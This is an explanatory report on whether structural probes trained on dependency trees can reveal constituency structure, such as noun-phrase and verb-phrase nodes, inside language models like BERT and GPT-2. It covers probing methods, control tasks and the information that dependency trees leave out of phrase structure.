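# Can dependency-based probes capture constituency structure and non-terminals in language models?

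## What are constituents, dependencies and probes?

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them, most often the next word from the ones before it. It learns from ordinary text, without being given grammar rules or tree diagrams, yet it writes grammatical sentences. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been looking inside these models for traces of the sentence structure that linguists describe. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from the numbers inside the language model. The best-known probe for syntax looks for dependency trees, in which every node is a word. Phrase-structure trees, the other common way to describe a sentence, also have nodes for groups of words, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. This report examines what, if anything, a probe built for dependency trees can reveal about those extra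 nodes.

Language software used to routinely parse sentences as a step toward working out their meaning. According to Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the main uses of syntactic structure are now interpreting language models and answering questions in the cognitive and social sciences.

### Phrase-structure trees

A constituent, or phrase, is a group of words that a grammar treats as one unit. One standard test is substitution. A group is probably a constituent if a pronoun or similar stand-in can replace it and the sentence stays grammatical. In "Cats chase mice daily", "do so" can stand in for "chase mice daily", as in "Cats chase mice daily, and foxes do so too", but no such stand-in can replace "mice daily". Different tests sometimes give conflicting results, so linguists normally apply several.

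A phrase-structure grammar (also called a context-free grammar) generates sentences and their constituents with rewrite rules. Jurafsky and Martin credit the formal version to Noam Chomsky in 1956 and, independently, John Backus in 1959. Each rule has a single symbol on the left of an arrow and one or more symbols on the right, and the arrow means "rewrite as". A grammar just big enough for the example is:

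- S → NP VP
- NP → Noun
- VP → Verb NP Adverb
- Noun → cats, or mice
- Verb → chase
- Adverb → daily

Start with S, for sentence. The first rule turns it into NP VP, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The NP becomes a Noun and then "cats". The VP becomes Verb NP Adverb, and those three become "chase", "mice" and "daily". The tree is a record of these steps. S sits at the top with two branches, an NP over "cats" and a VP, and the VP has three branches of its own. The same tree in brackets is:

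`[S [NP [Noun cats]] [VP [Verb chase] [NP [Noun mice]] [Adverb daily]]]`

The words at the bottom are the terminals. The symbols above them, which don't appear in the sentence, are the non-terminals. Formally, Noun, Verb and Adverb are non-terminals too, but each covers a single word and only gives its part of speech. The interesting ones here are S, NP and VP, which can cover several words. The example has one S, one VP and two NPs.

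A different grammar would group the same words differently. If we replace the VP rule with two rules, VP → VP Adverb and VP → Verb NP, "chase mice" gets its own node inside the larger verb phrase. Substitution gives some support to this grouping, since in "Cats chase mice daily, and foxes do so weekly" the words "do so" stand for "chase mice" alone. So when someone reports that a model's constituents match the correct tree, that tree is always the one given by a particular grammar.

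### Dependency trees

Dependency grammar has no phrase symbols. It links each word, as a dependent, directly to its head, the word that organises its group. In the example, "chase" is the head of the other three words, with "cats" as its subject, "mice" as its object and "daily" as a modifier. "Chase" has no head and is the root of the tree. Jurafsky and Martin define a dependency tree by three conditions: exactly one root without a head, exactly one head for every other word, and a single path from the root to each word. The four words therefore give four nodes and three links, and no node corresponds to the verb phrase "chase mice daily".

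Engineers like the dependency format. It links a verb directly to its subject and object, where a phrase-structure tree may place several nodes between them, and it copes better with languages with fairly free word order, such as Czech. In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy counted about 14,900 papers on dependency grammar and about 3,630 on constituency grammar in the main archive of computational linguistics. Theoretical linguists tend to prefer constituency grammar, which is partly why people ask whether results about dependencies also apply to constituency.

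### Where the trees come from

To train or test a probe, researchers need a treebank, which is a collection of sentences that already have trees. For English phrase structure, they usually use the Penn Treebank. Its verb phrases are very flat. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it uses about 4,500 rules for expanding VP, with separate rules for a verb followed by one prepositional phrase, by two, by three and so on. Its annotators would probably have given "chase mice daily" a single VP with three branches, as in the first grammar above. Kennedy points out that this flat structure differs from Minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's theory, in which every node has exactly two branches.

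Universal Dependencies, an open project, is the largest collection of dependency treebanks. Its almost 200 treebanks cover more than 100 languages and share a list of 37 relations, such as subject, object and determiner.

The most widely used English dependency treebanks, however, started out as phrase-structure treebanks. A program converts them using head-finding rules, which pick the main branch under each node, and then discards the phrase nodes. The rule for VP picks the verb, so "mice" and "daily" become dependents of "chase". The rule for S picks the VP, whose head is "chase", so "cats" also becomes a dependent of "chase". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained the structural probe on Penn Treebank sentences with dependency trees converted in this way. The probe is a learned linear map under which squared distances between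 word vectors approximate distances in the tree. In experiments like this, a sentence's dependency tree and phrase-structure tree come from the same human annotation, so they are not independent evidence about its syntax.

### Hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, may have 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer computes a new vector for every token in two main steps. First, an operation called attention adds a weighted sum of information from other tokens' vectors to the token's own vector, giving the most relevant tokens the largest weights. Then a small network processes the result. The vector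 for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

The smaller version of BERT, a model that many probing studies use, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. If every word of "Cats chase mice daily" is one token, BERT computes four hidden states for the sentence at each layer, not counting those for the special markers added to the input. When a tokenizer splits a word, researchers usually average the vectors of the pieces, as Hewitt and Manning did.

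A dependency tree fits this arrangement exactly because each word has one node and one vector. A phrase-structure tree also has nodes for phrases, such as the VP, but the architecture has no separate vectors for them. If the model represents the VP at all, the information must be in the vectors of individual tokens.

Which tokens could represent the whole verb phrase "chase mice daily" depends on the model. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so any word's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. Most current chatbots use models whose attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state of "chase" can't reflect "mice" or "daily". The whole verb phrase first becomes available at "daily".

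### Linear probes

Suppose the property of interest is part of speech. The researcher runs the model over annotated sentences, saves the hidden states of one layer and leaves the model's own weights untouched. The probe is then a linear function of a single hidden state $h$:

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. With 45 possible tags, the probe outputs 45 scores, and the tag with the highest score is the prediction. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training.

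High accuracy means that the information is linearly accessible, that is, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state can extract it. Bau Lab warns in its course page *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* that high accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Some researchers therefore use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can also detect non-linear patterns.

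Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if the hidden states preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A powerful probe's good score might therefore reflect what the probe learned from the treebank and tell us little about the language model. Researchers commonly use two safeguards against this.

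### Comparison with random weights

One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing about syntax, but its vectors still contain some information about which word is where, and a probe can score fairly well using only that information.

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, used linear probes to rebuild whole Penn Treebank trees. They scored the result by labelled F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a constituent as right only if both its words and its category are right. Probes reached 80.4 on BERT and 82.6 on RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. They reached 51.4 on a BERT with random layers, which kept BERT's trained input vectors and so still had useful information about individual words. The evidence for syntax learned by the layers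 is therefore the gap of 29 to 31 points above this baseline.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The other safeguard tests the probe's capacity to memorise. A probe for part of speech might simply learn that "walk" is usually a verb, and ignore everything that the model has computed about the sentence around it. To find out how far a probe could get in this way, Hewitt and Liang give it a control task. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabel the corpus accordingly, so that "mice" might be a preposition wherever it occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, and the probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

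$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for predicting each word's head. It randomly assigns each vocabulary item to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. They ran both pairs of tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates BERT. The bilinear probe in the table is a linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

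| Probe (default settings) | Task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | head of each word | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | head of each word | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the MLP gained 0.1 points of accuracy but lost more than 21 points of selectivity. On heads, it learned the meaningless rules slightly better than the real syntax. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy.

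Each safeguard can also correct a misleading result from the other. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. This means word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information to reach its score, presumably drawn from context.

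Two papers question selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build them, because in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn random tags. Its own probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.5% on them. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, which penalises a probe for the effort it needs as well as for its errors.

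A more practical difficulty for work on phrases is that selectivity is most informative for comparing probes or layers on one task, and is a poor way to compare different tasks. Arps and colleagues predicted a label for each pair of words, so their control task gave every pair of vocabulary items a random label. This control is harder to memorise than one for single words because there are far more pairs than words. Selectivity was 59.9 points on this task and 16.9 on a simpler task with single words, but much of that difference may come from the controls.

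Researchers still use and adapt this method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning. A probe could easily rely on a state's position in the chain as a shortcut, so one of the paper's controls assigns random labels by position instead of by word.

### Brackets, labels and internal states

A probe that passes both checks may still have detected any of three different things, which discussions of syntax in language models often conflate.

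- **Can the brackets be recovered?** This asks only for the division into constituents, for instance that "chase mice daily" forms a unit and "cats chase" does not. A method could get every bracket right and have no idea which phrases are noun phrases.
- **Can the labels be recovered?** Here the probe has to supply the category, NP or VP. Some experiments tell the probe where the phrase begins and ends and ask only for its name, so success with labels does not imply success with brackets.
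- **Does the model have an internal state that stands for the phrase?** This would be a vector, or a part of one, that represents "chase mice daily" as a unit and that later layers make use of. A probe can piece together brackets and labels from separate facts about the individual words, even if the model never does so itself.

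## How does a structural probe find a dependency tree in a model's activations?

A part-of-speech probe takes one hidden state at a time as input. A tree involves all the words of a sentence, so a probe for trees needs a different target. Hewitt and Manning chose tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words. In "Cats chase mice daily", "chase" is the head of the other three words, so its distance to each of them is 1, and the distance between any two of the others is 2. They hypothesized that some part of the hidden states has a matching geometry, in which words that are close in the tree are close together.

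### The distance probe

Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the hidden states of two words at the same layer. The probe consists of a single matrix $B$. It multiplies the difference between the two vectors by $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

This is the squared straight-line distance after $B$ has stretched, rotated or flattened the space. In BERT-large, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers. If $B$ has 64 rows, each word becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space.

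Training adjusts $B$ to bring these squared distances as near as possible to the tree distances $d_T$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

The outer sum runs over the training sentences and the inner one over all pairs of words in a sentence. A sentence of $|s|$ words has $|s|^2$ pairs, so dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating the outer sum.

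The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. If $B$ were fitted to a single sentence of a dozen words, a good fit would show almost nothing, because with 1,024 numbers per word some matrix will almost always reproduce the distances exactly. The evidence comes from applying a fixed $B$ to sentences not used in training.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, but they left the reason open. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) explains that plain distances can't always match the distances in a tree. In the four-word example, "chase" must be 1 away from both "cats" and "mice", which must be 2 apart, so "chase" lies exactly halfway between them. By the same argument, it lies exactly halfway between "cats" and "daily". "Mice" and "daily" would then be at the same point, although the tree puts them 2 apart.

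Squaring the distances removes the contradiction. If "chase" is at the origin and the other three words are one unit away along perpendicular axes, each is at squared distance 1 from "chase" and, by Pythagoras, 1 + 1 = 2 from the others. Coenen and colleagues proved that any tree with $n$ nodes fits exactly into $n-1$ dimensions if every link gets its own perpendicular direction. Real hidden states only approximate this. In BERT-large, the average squared distance between directly linked words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, although their tree distance is always 1.

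Distances are symmetric, so they can't show whether "chase" is the head of "mice" or the reverse. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for that, with its own matrix $B$, so that the squared length of $Bh_i$ approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. Neither probe identifies the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Polar Probe, which also trains the direction of the vector between two linked words to indicate the type of link and which word is the head.

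### From distances to a tree

The predicted distances are not whole numbers, so a further step is needed to turn them into a tree. Hewitt and Manning used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without loops and has the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to sort the word pairs from nearest to farthest and link each pair in turn unless the link would close a loop.

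Suppose a probe produced these distances for the example:

| Pair | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|
| chase – mice | 0.9 |
| cats – chase | 1.2 |
| chase – daily | 1.4 |
| mice – daily | 1.6 |
| cats – mice | 2.3 |
| cats – daily | 2.5 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, so the procedure stops there, with the correct tree. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS:

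$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\text{number of treebank links that the predicted tree contains}}{\text{number of links in the treebank tree}}$$

The score here is 3/3. If the value for "mice – daily" had been 1.3, that pair would have replaced "chase – daily" and the score would have been 2/3. The procedure returns a tree for any set of numbers, even random ones, so getting a tree is not in itself evidence of syntax.

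Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, proved that the exact distances between words in a dependency tree determine the undirected tree, and vice versa. Linking every pair of words at distance 1 gives the tree, and counting steps along the tree gives the distances. The probe's training target therefore contains the same information as the undirected tree.

### The original results

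Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT on the Penn Treebank and excluded punctuation from the scoring. The table shows results for each model's reported layer with the highest UUAS. The distance correlation is a rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. The last column comes from the depth probe.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root word found (%) |
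|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with neighbours' vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| ELMo with a random contextual layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

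Almost half of all dependency links join neighbouring words, so much of the task is easy, as the first row shows. The random layer does better, but its trees are mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's trained layer scores 17 points higher than the random layer, which is the best evidence in the table that ELMo learned syntax in training. Hewitt and Manning also found that accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, so the relevant information fits into a small part of the hidden state.

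These numbers depend on the training objective as well as on the language model. Maudslay and colleagues kept the same matrix $B$ but trained it as a parser. Their loss compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the current minimum spanning tree, and does not constrain the other distances. On a multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. A linear map can therefore reach a higher UUAS than a structural probe does.

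### Nonsense sentences

A probe might also score well partly because of what the words mean. Anyone who knows what cats do to mice can link the words of the example without much grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested this with nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". A reader of that poem can tell that "slithy" describes "toves" without knowing what either word means.

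They trained two probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of online text with Universal Dependencies trees. They then tested the probes on about 1,400 other sentences, both in their original form and with many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by pseudowords. Each pseudoword had the same part of speech and inflection as the word it replaced, so the correct trees stayed the same. The activations came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a 2019 model in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

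The parser-style probe, one of the two tested, lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS, but on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by distance correlation and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and always returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

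The probes make some use of meaning, or at least of familiar words. Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about the models, because the fault may lie in the probes, which were trained only on real words. Tokenization may also have affected the results, since tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar words into pieces and the experiment used only the first piece's vector for each split word.

A later test with real words produced much smaller losses. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaced content words with others that occur in the same syntactic context elsewhere in the treebank, so a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. Annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that doesn't use dependency relations. The test used DepProbe, which is related to the structural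 probe but also predicts the direction and type of each link. The score in the table is the percentage of English words for which DepProbe found the right head.

| Model | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| mGPT (multilingual, backward attention) | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| RoBERTa | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-2 | 53.1 | 49.5 |

The largest loss in any of the five languages was 12.6 points, for mGPT on Arabic. The two experiments use different probes and scores, so their numbers can't be compared exactly. But such a probe seems to recover most of what it otherwise would even when the sentence makes no sense.

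### Errors caused by nearby words

Word order causes more trouble. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural and Polar Probes on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of two 2023 models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Besides natural text, they tested them on 80,000 generated sentences of three main kinds, each with one to three levels of nesting:

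- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- **Centre embedding:** "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- **Right branching:** "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They also varied the gap between subject and verb by inserting adverbs rather than nouns, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth. For links about ten levels down in natural sentences, the trained probes did no better than distances between raw hidden states, without the matrix $B$. In centre-embedded sentences, though, the innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") are both the deepest pair and the closest, and accuracy was higher for inner pairs than for outer ones, so distance evidently mattered more than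 depth. How predictable the words were made little difference, which fits the small losses on nonsense made of real words.

The Polar Probe produced mostly wrong trees even when a sentence had only one prepositional phrase. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree has only one path between any two words, so the path from "mouse" to "cat" then runs through the verb, and the tree no longer groups "the mouse by the cat" as a constituent that serves as the subject. The error was more common when the two nouns agreed in number, and somewhat less common with BERT, which is bidirectional.

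Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases $B$ toward short links. The models might also encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or might not represent these structures properly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Which links a probe recovers

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained 64-row structural probes on the Penn Treebank at many points inside five models. They broke UUAS down into the share of links recovered for each of 42 grammatical relations. Overall scores were close together, with BERT-base peaking at 81.5 and GPT-J-6B, a model with about 6 billion parameters, at 78.3, but a RoBERTa trained only on sentences with shuffled words reached 9.3.

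The differences between relations were much larger. Probes did best on fixed combinations of neighbouring words, such as "as well as", and on the auxiliary of a passive verb. They did better on objects than on subjects. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity doesn't explain the poor results on these adverbial clauses, which are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries.

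Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variance in BERT-base's recovery rates. Recovery was lower for relations that typically span more words and, with typical span held constant, higher for relations whose spans vary more. It was also lower for relations whose heads are a more varied set of words. Vigneaux and colleagues measured the variety of heads with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. They interpreted its effect as a limit on abstraction, because the variety of verbs shouldn't matter if a model represents "object of" in the same way for every verb. The pattern was similar in all five models and disappeared in the model trained on shuffled sentences, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring. But they trained only one probe at each point, so they did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

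The breakdown also shows that the overall score depends little on how well a probe handles large constituents. Determiners, nouns that modify other nouns, prepositions and the objects of prepositions make up 42% of all links in the development data, and these four relations mostly join words within or around noun phrases. Adverbial clauses and parataxis, the two relations on which the probe does worst, together make up 1%, so a probe could miss all of them and lose only about one point of UUAS.

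### The order in which links appear

The experiments so far examine one layer at a time. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked in what order a model builds the parts of a tree across its layers. They divided the links in each sentence into two groups. The macro-structure consists of the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, and the micro-structures are the links inside each dependent's own phrase. In one of their examples, "The concert caused a major stir", the macro-structure is "caused – concert" and "caused – stir". The micro-structures are "the – concert" in the subject, and "a – stir" and "major – stir" in the object.

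For each layer $\ell$, the method first combines a word's hidden states from the bottom of the model up to that layer:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} a_k h_i^k$$

Here $h_i^k$ is the hidden state of word $i$ at layer $k$. The weights $a_k$ are positive, sum to 1, and are learned along with the scaling factor $\gamma$. A new matrix $B_\ell$ then serves as a structural probe on these averages. The minimum spanning tree gives a UUAS, $S(\ell)$, for each group of links. Because the average at a later layer still includes the earlier layers, the score levels off in the upper layers, whereas it falls when a probe takes each layer separately.

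The expected layer then summarises where the improvement occurs:

$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by the gain in score at each layer. If a three-layer model scored 40 at the input and then 60, 70 and 80, the gains would be 20, 10 and 10, and the expected layer would be (1×20 + 2×10 + 3×10) / 40 = 1.75. This measures where the gains are concentrated, not how good the final score is.

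The data were 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them used for training. An automatic parser produced the trees. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had a higher expected layer than any of the micro-structures for all four sentence patterns. So links inside subject and object phrases tend to appear in lower layers than links to the main verb, which Someya and colleagues call a bottom-up derivation. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, as its expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together.

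The finding suggests that BERT assembles noun phrases before clauses, which would be evidence of constituency, but word distance could also explain it. Links inside noun phrases are usually short. In the Penn Treebank data of Vigneaux and colleagues, 90% of determiner links span at most three words, compared with seven for subject links. The same study found that deeper layers are better at recovering long links. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as support for the bottom-up account, but a model that handled short links before long ones would produce much the same order without grouping words into phrases. Comparing the two kinds of link at equal word distances would help separate the explanations.

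Someya and colleagues also tested whether the order matters for behaviour. They generated 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". They scored each sentence by masking each token in turn and combining BERT's probabilities for the masked tokens. The grammatical version scored higher in 984 pairs for BERT-base and 983 for BERT-large.

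Someya and colleagues then compared the expected layers for the successes and the failures. In BERT-base, the macro-structure appeared earlier in the failures than in the successes, while in BERT-large it appeared later. They infer that there is an optimal range of layers for linking the subject to the verb, and that doing so too early or too late leads to errors. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models' results point in opposite directions. The error bars show variation between five training runs of the probe, and don't measure how much the result would change with a different sample of sentences. The experiment was also purely observational, so it did not test whether shifting the timing would harm agreement.

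Someya and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their method may not apply directly to constituency grammar. It compares words with words, as dependency grammar does, and they write that "analyzing distances between tokens does not capture the hierarchical structures represented by non-terminals".

This is true of the training target, because no distance in a dependency tree starts or ends at an NP or a VP, but it is less certain of what the distances can reveal. In "The concert caused a major stir", the micro-links of the object connect exactly the words of the noun phrase "a major stir", and *Derivational Probing* itself describes such links as noun phrases. Word-to-word distances can therefore carry some information about which words belong together. The distances also don't have to come from a dependency tree, since researchers have trained structural probes on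 distances between words in phrase-structure trees.

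## What does a dependency tree leave out of phrase structure?

A dependency tree has no nodes for phrases, but it implies some of them. Covington (1994), in *An Empirically Motivated Reinterpretation of Dependency Grammar*, gives the usual definition of a constituent as a word together with all its direct and indirect dependents, so each subtree gives one phrase. In Covington's example "The old dog chased the cat into the garden", the subtrees of more than one word are "the old dog", "the cat", "into the garden", "the garden" and the whole sentence. A Penn Treebank-style tree would have all five and add only the verb phrase, "chased the cat into the garden".

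The verb phrase is missing because its head, "chased", is also the head of the sentence. The subtree under "chased" includes the subject as well, so no subtree covers the verb phrase alone. In the simpler sentence "Cats chase mice daily", every other word depends directly on "chase", so the only subtree of more than one word is the whole sentence. The tree has no subtree for "chase mice daily" or for the smaller group "chase mice".

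### One dependency tree, several phrase-structure trees

Suppose that every phrase has exactly two branches, so a head joins its dependents one at a time. Three such trees reduce to the star around "chase":

- (Cats ((chase mice) daily)), where "chase" joins "mice", then "daily", then "cats"
- ((Cats (chase mice)) daily), where it joins "mice", then "cats", then "daily"
- (((Cats chase) mice) daily), where it joins "cats", then "mice", then "daily"

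In general, let a head have $l$ dependents on its left and $r$ on its right, and let every phrase be an unbroken stretch of words. "Chase" can't join "daily" before "mice", because that would leave a gap. So the only choice at each step is whether to add the nearest remaining dependent on the left or the nearest one on the right. The head needs $l + r$ steps to join all its dependents, and $l$ of these go left. The number of possible orders is therefore

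$$\binom{l+r}{l} = \frac{(l+r)!}{l!\,r!}$$

Different orders always give different trees, because two orders create phrases that cover different words at the first step where they differ. For "chase", $l = 1$ and $r = 2$, which gives three trees. A verb with two dependents before it and three after it fits ten trees. When several words in a sentence have dependents on both sides, their counts multiply.

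The star still rules out some phrase structures. Of the five binary trees over four words, two don't fit the star because they contain the phrase "mice daily", in which neither word depends on the other. If phrases may have more than two branches, five more trees fit, including the flat Penn-style analysis, (Cats (chase mice daily)).

Even a perfect dependency probe couldn't tell these eight phrase-structure trees apart, because its target distances are the same for all of them. Distances measured in the trees themselves would differ.

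A distance probe without a depth probe recovers even less, because it doesn't identify the root. If "cats" were the root of the star, the subtree under "chase" would be the missing verb phrase, "chase mice daily".

### How many phrases are missing

Arps and colleagues compared the word groups under the nodes of dependency and phrase-structure trees for the Penn Treebank, ignoring labels. They found that 97% of the groups in the dependency trees also occur in the phrase-structure trees, but only 54% of the groups in the phrase-structure trees occur in the dependency trees. Dependency trees therefore rarely contradict the treebank's phrases, but they omit almost half of them. In a sentence containing "am walking on the moon", for example, the treebank has one VP for "am walking on the moon" and another for "walking on the moon". The dependency tree has neither, because "walking" is the head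 of the whole sentence and the group under it therefore includes every word.

Xia and Palmer (2001), in *Converting Dependency Structures to Phrase Structures*, had already found nearly the same figure using a different method. They reduced one section of the Penn Treebank to dependency trees and tried to rebuild the phrases with three algorithms.

| Rebuilding method | Treebank brackets recovered (%) | Rebuilt brackets that are correct (%) |
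|---|---|---|
| One phrase for each word that has dependents | 54.2 | 91.5 |
| Two levels of phrase for every word | 81.3 | 32.8 |
| Rules written for the Penn Treebank | 86.2 | 88.7 |

Giving every word two levels of phrase recovers far more of the treebank's brackets, but it produces about two and a half times as many brackets as the treebank has. The treebank-specific rules are more selective. For instance, they specify that a verb can project to a VP and the VP to an S, and they specify which dependents may attach at each level.

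A program can also learn the conversion. Kong, Rush and Smith (2015), in *Transforming Dependencies into Phrase Structures*, trained one on Penn Treebank trees. Given correct dependencies and parts of speech, it reached a labelled F1 of 97.7, and even with 5% of the training data it reached 95.8. So a program that has learned the treebank's conventions, such as placing the object inside the VP and the subject outside it, can predict most of the missing phrases.

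A researcher could obtain good phrase-structure trees by feeding a dependency probe's output into such a converter. These trees would not show that the language model represents verb phrases, because the converter would have added the VP nodes.

### Labels, stacked phrases and silent nodes

Xia and Palmer regard category labels as the main information that dependency trees lack. A phrase's label can often be inferred from its head's part of speech, since a phrase headed by a noun is usually a noun phrase. But this inference needs a convention linking parts of speech to phrase labels, because NP and N are different symbols in a pure phrase-structure grammar, as Covington (2001) notes in *A Fundamental Algorithm for Dependency Parsing (with corrections)*. The inference also has exceptions. The adjective "rich" heads a noun phrase in "the rich are getting richer", and a single verb can head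 a VP, an S and a subordinate clause at once.

Phrases that share a head can also matter for meaning. Covington's 1994 paper gives the example "a young long-haired student and an older one", where "one" stands for "long-haired student", which is more than the noun but less than the full noun phrase. In the dependency tree, "a", "young" and "long-haired" all depend directly on "student", so no subtree corresponds to what "one" replaces. Similarly, a "typical French house" is typical of French houses, not just both typical and French.

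"Intentionally knocked twice" can mean that someone intended to knock two times, or that someone knocked intentionally on two occasions. Phrase structure separates the readings as (intentionally (knocked twice)) and ((intentionally knocked) twice). The verb has one dependent on each side, so the formula gives two phrase-structure trees, but both readings have the same dependency tree.

Covington's solution keeps the dependency tree but changes the rule for reading phrases from it. Complements such as objects join the head first, then modifiers join one at a time, starting with the nearest, and a determiner joins last. The rule still allows more than one tree when a head has modifiers on both sides. Covington welcomes this because expressions like "intentionally knocked twice" are ambiguous.

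Applying this rule requires knowing which dependents are complements and which are modifiers. Kennedy points out that dependency grammar uses the labels on the links to distinguish arguments from adjuncts, while Minimalism gives them different positions in the tree. In the example, the object "mice" and the adjunct "daily" are both one link from "chase", but their labels differ. A labelled dependency tree therefore contains part of the missing information. The Polar Probe could in principle supply that part, but the structural probe could not.

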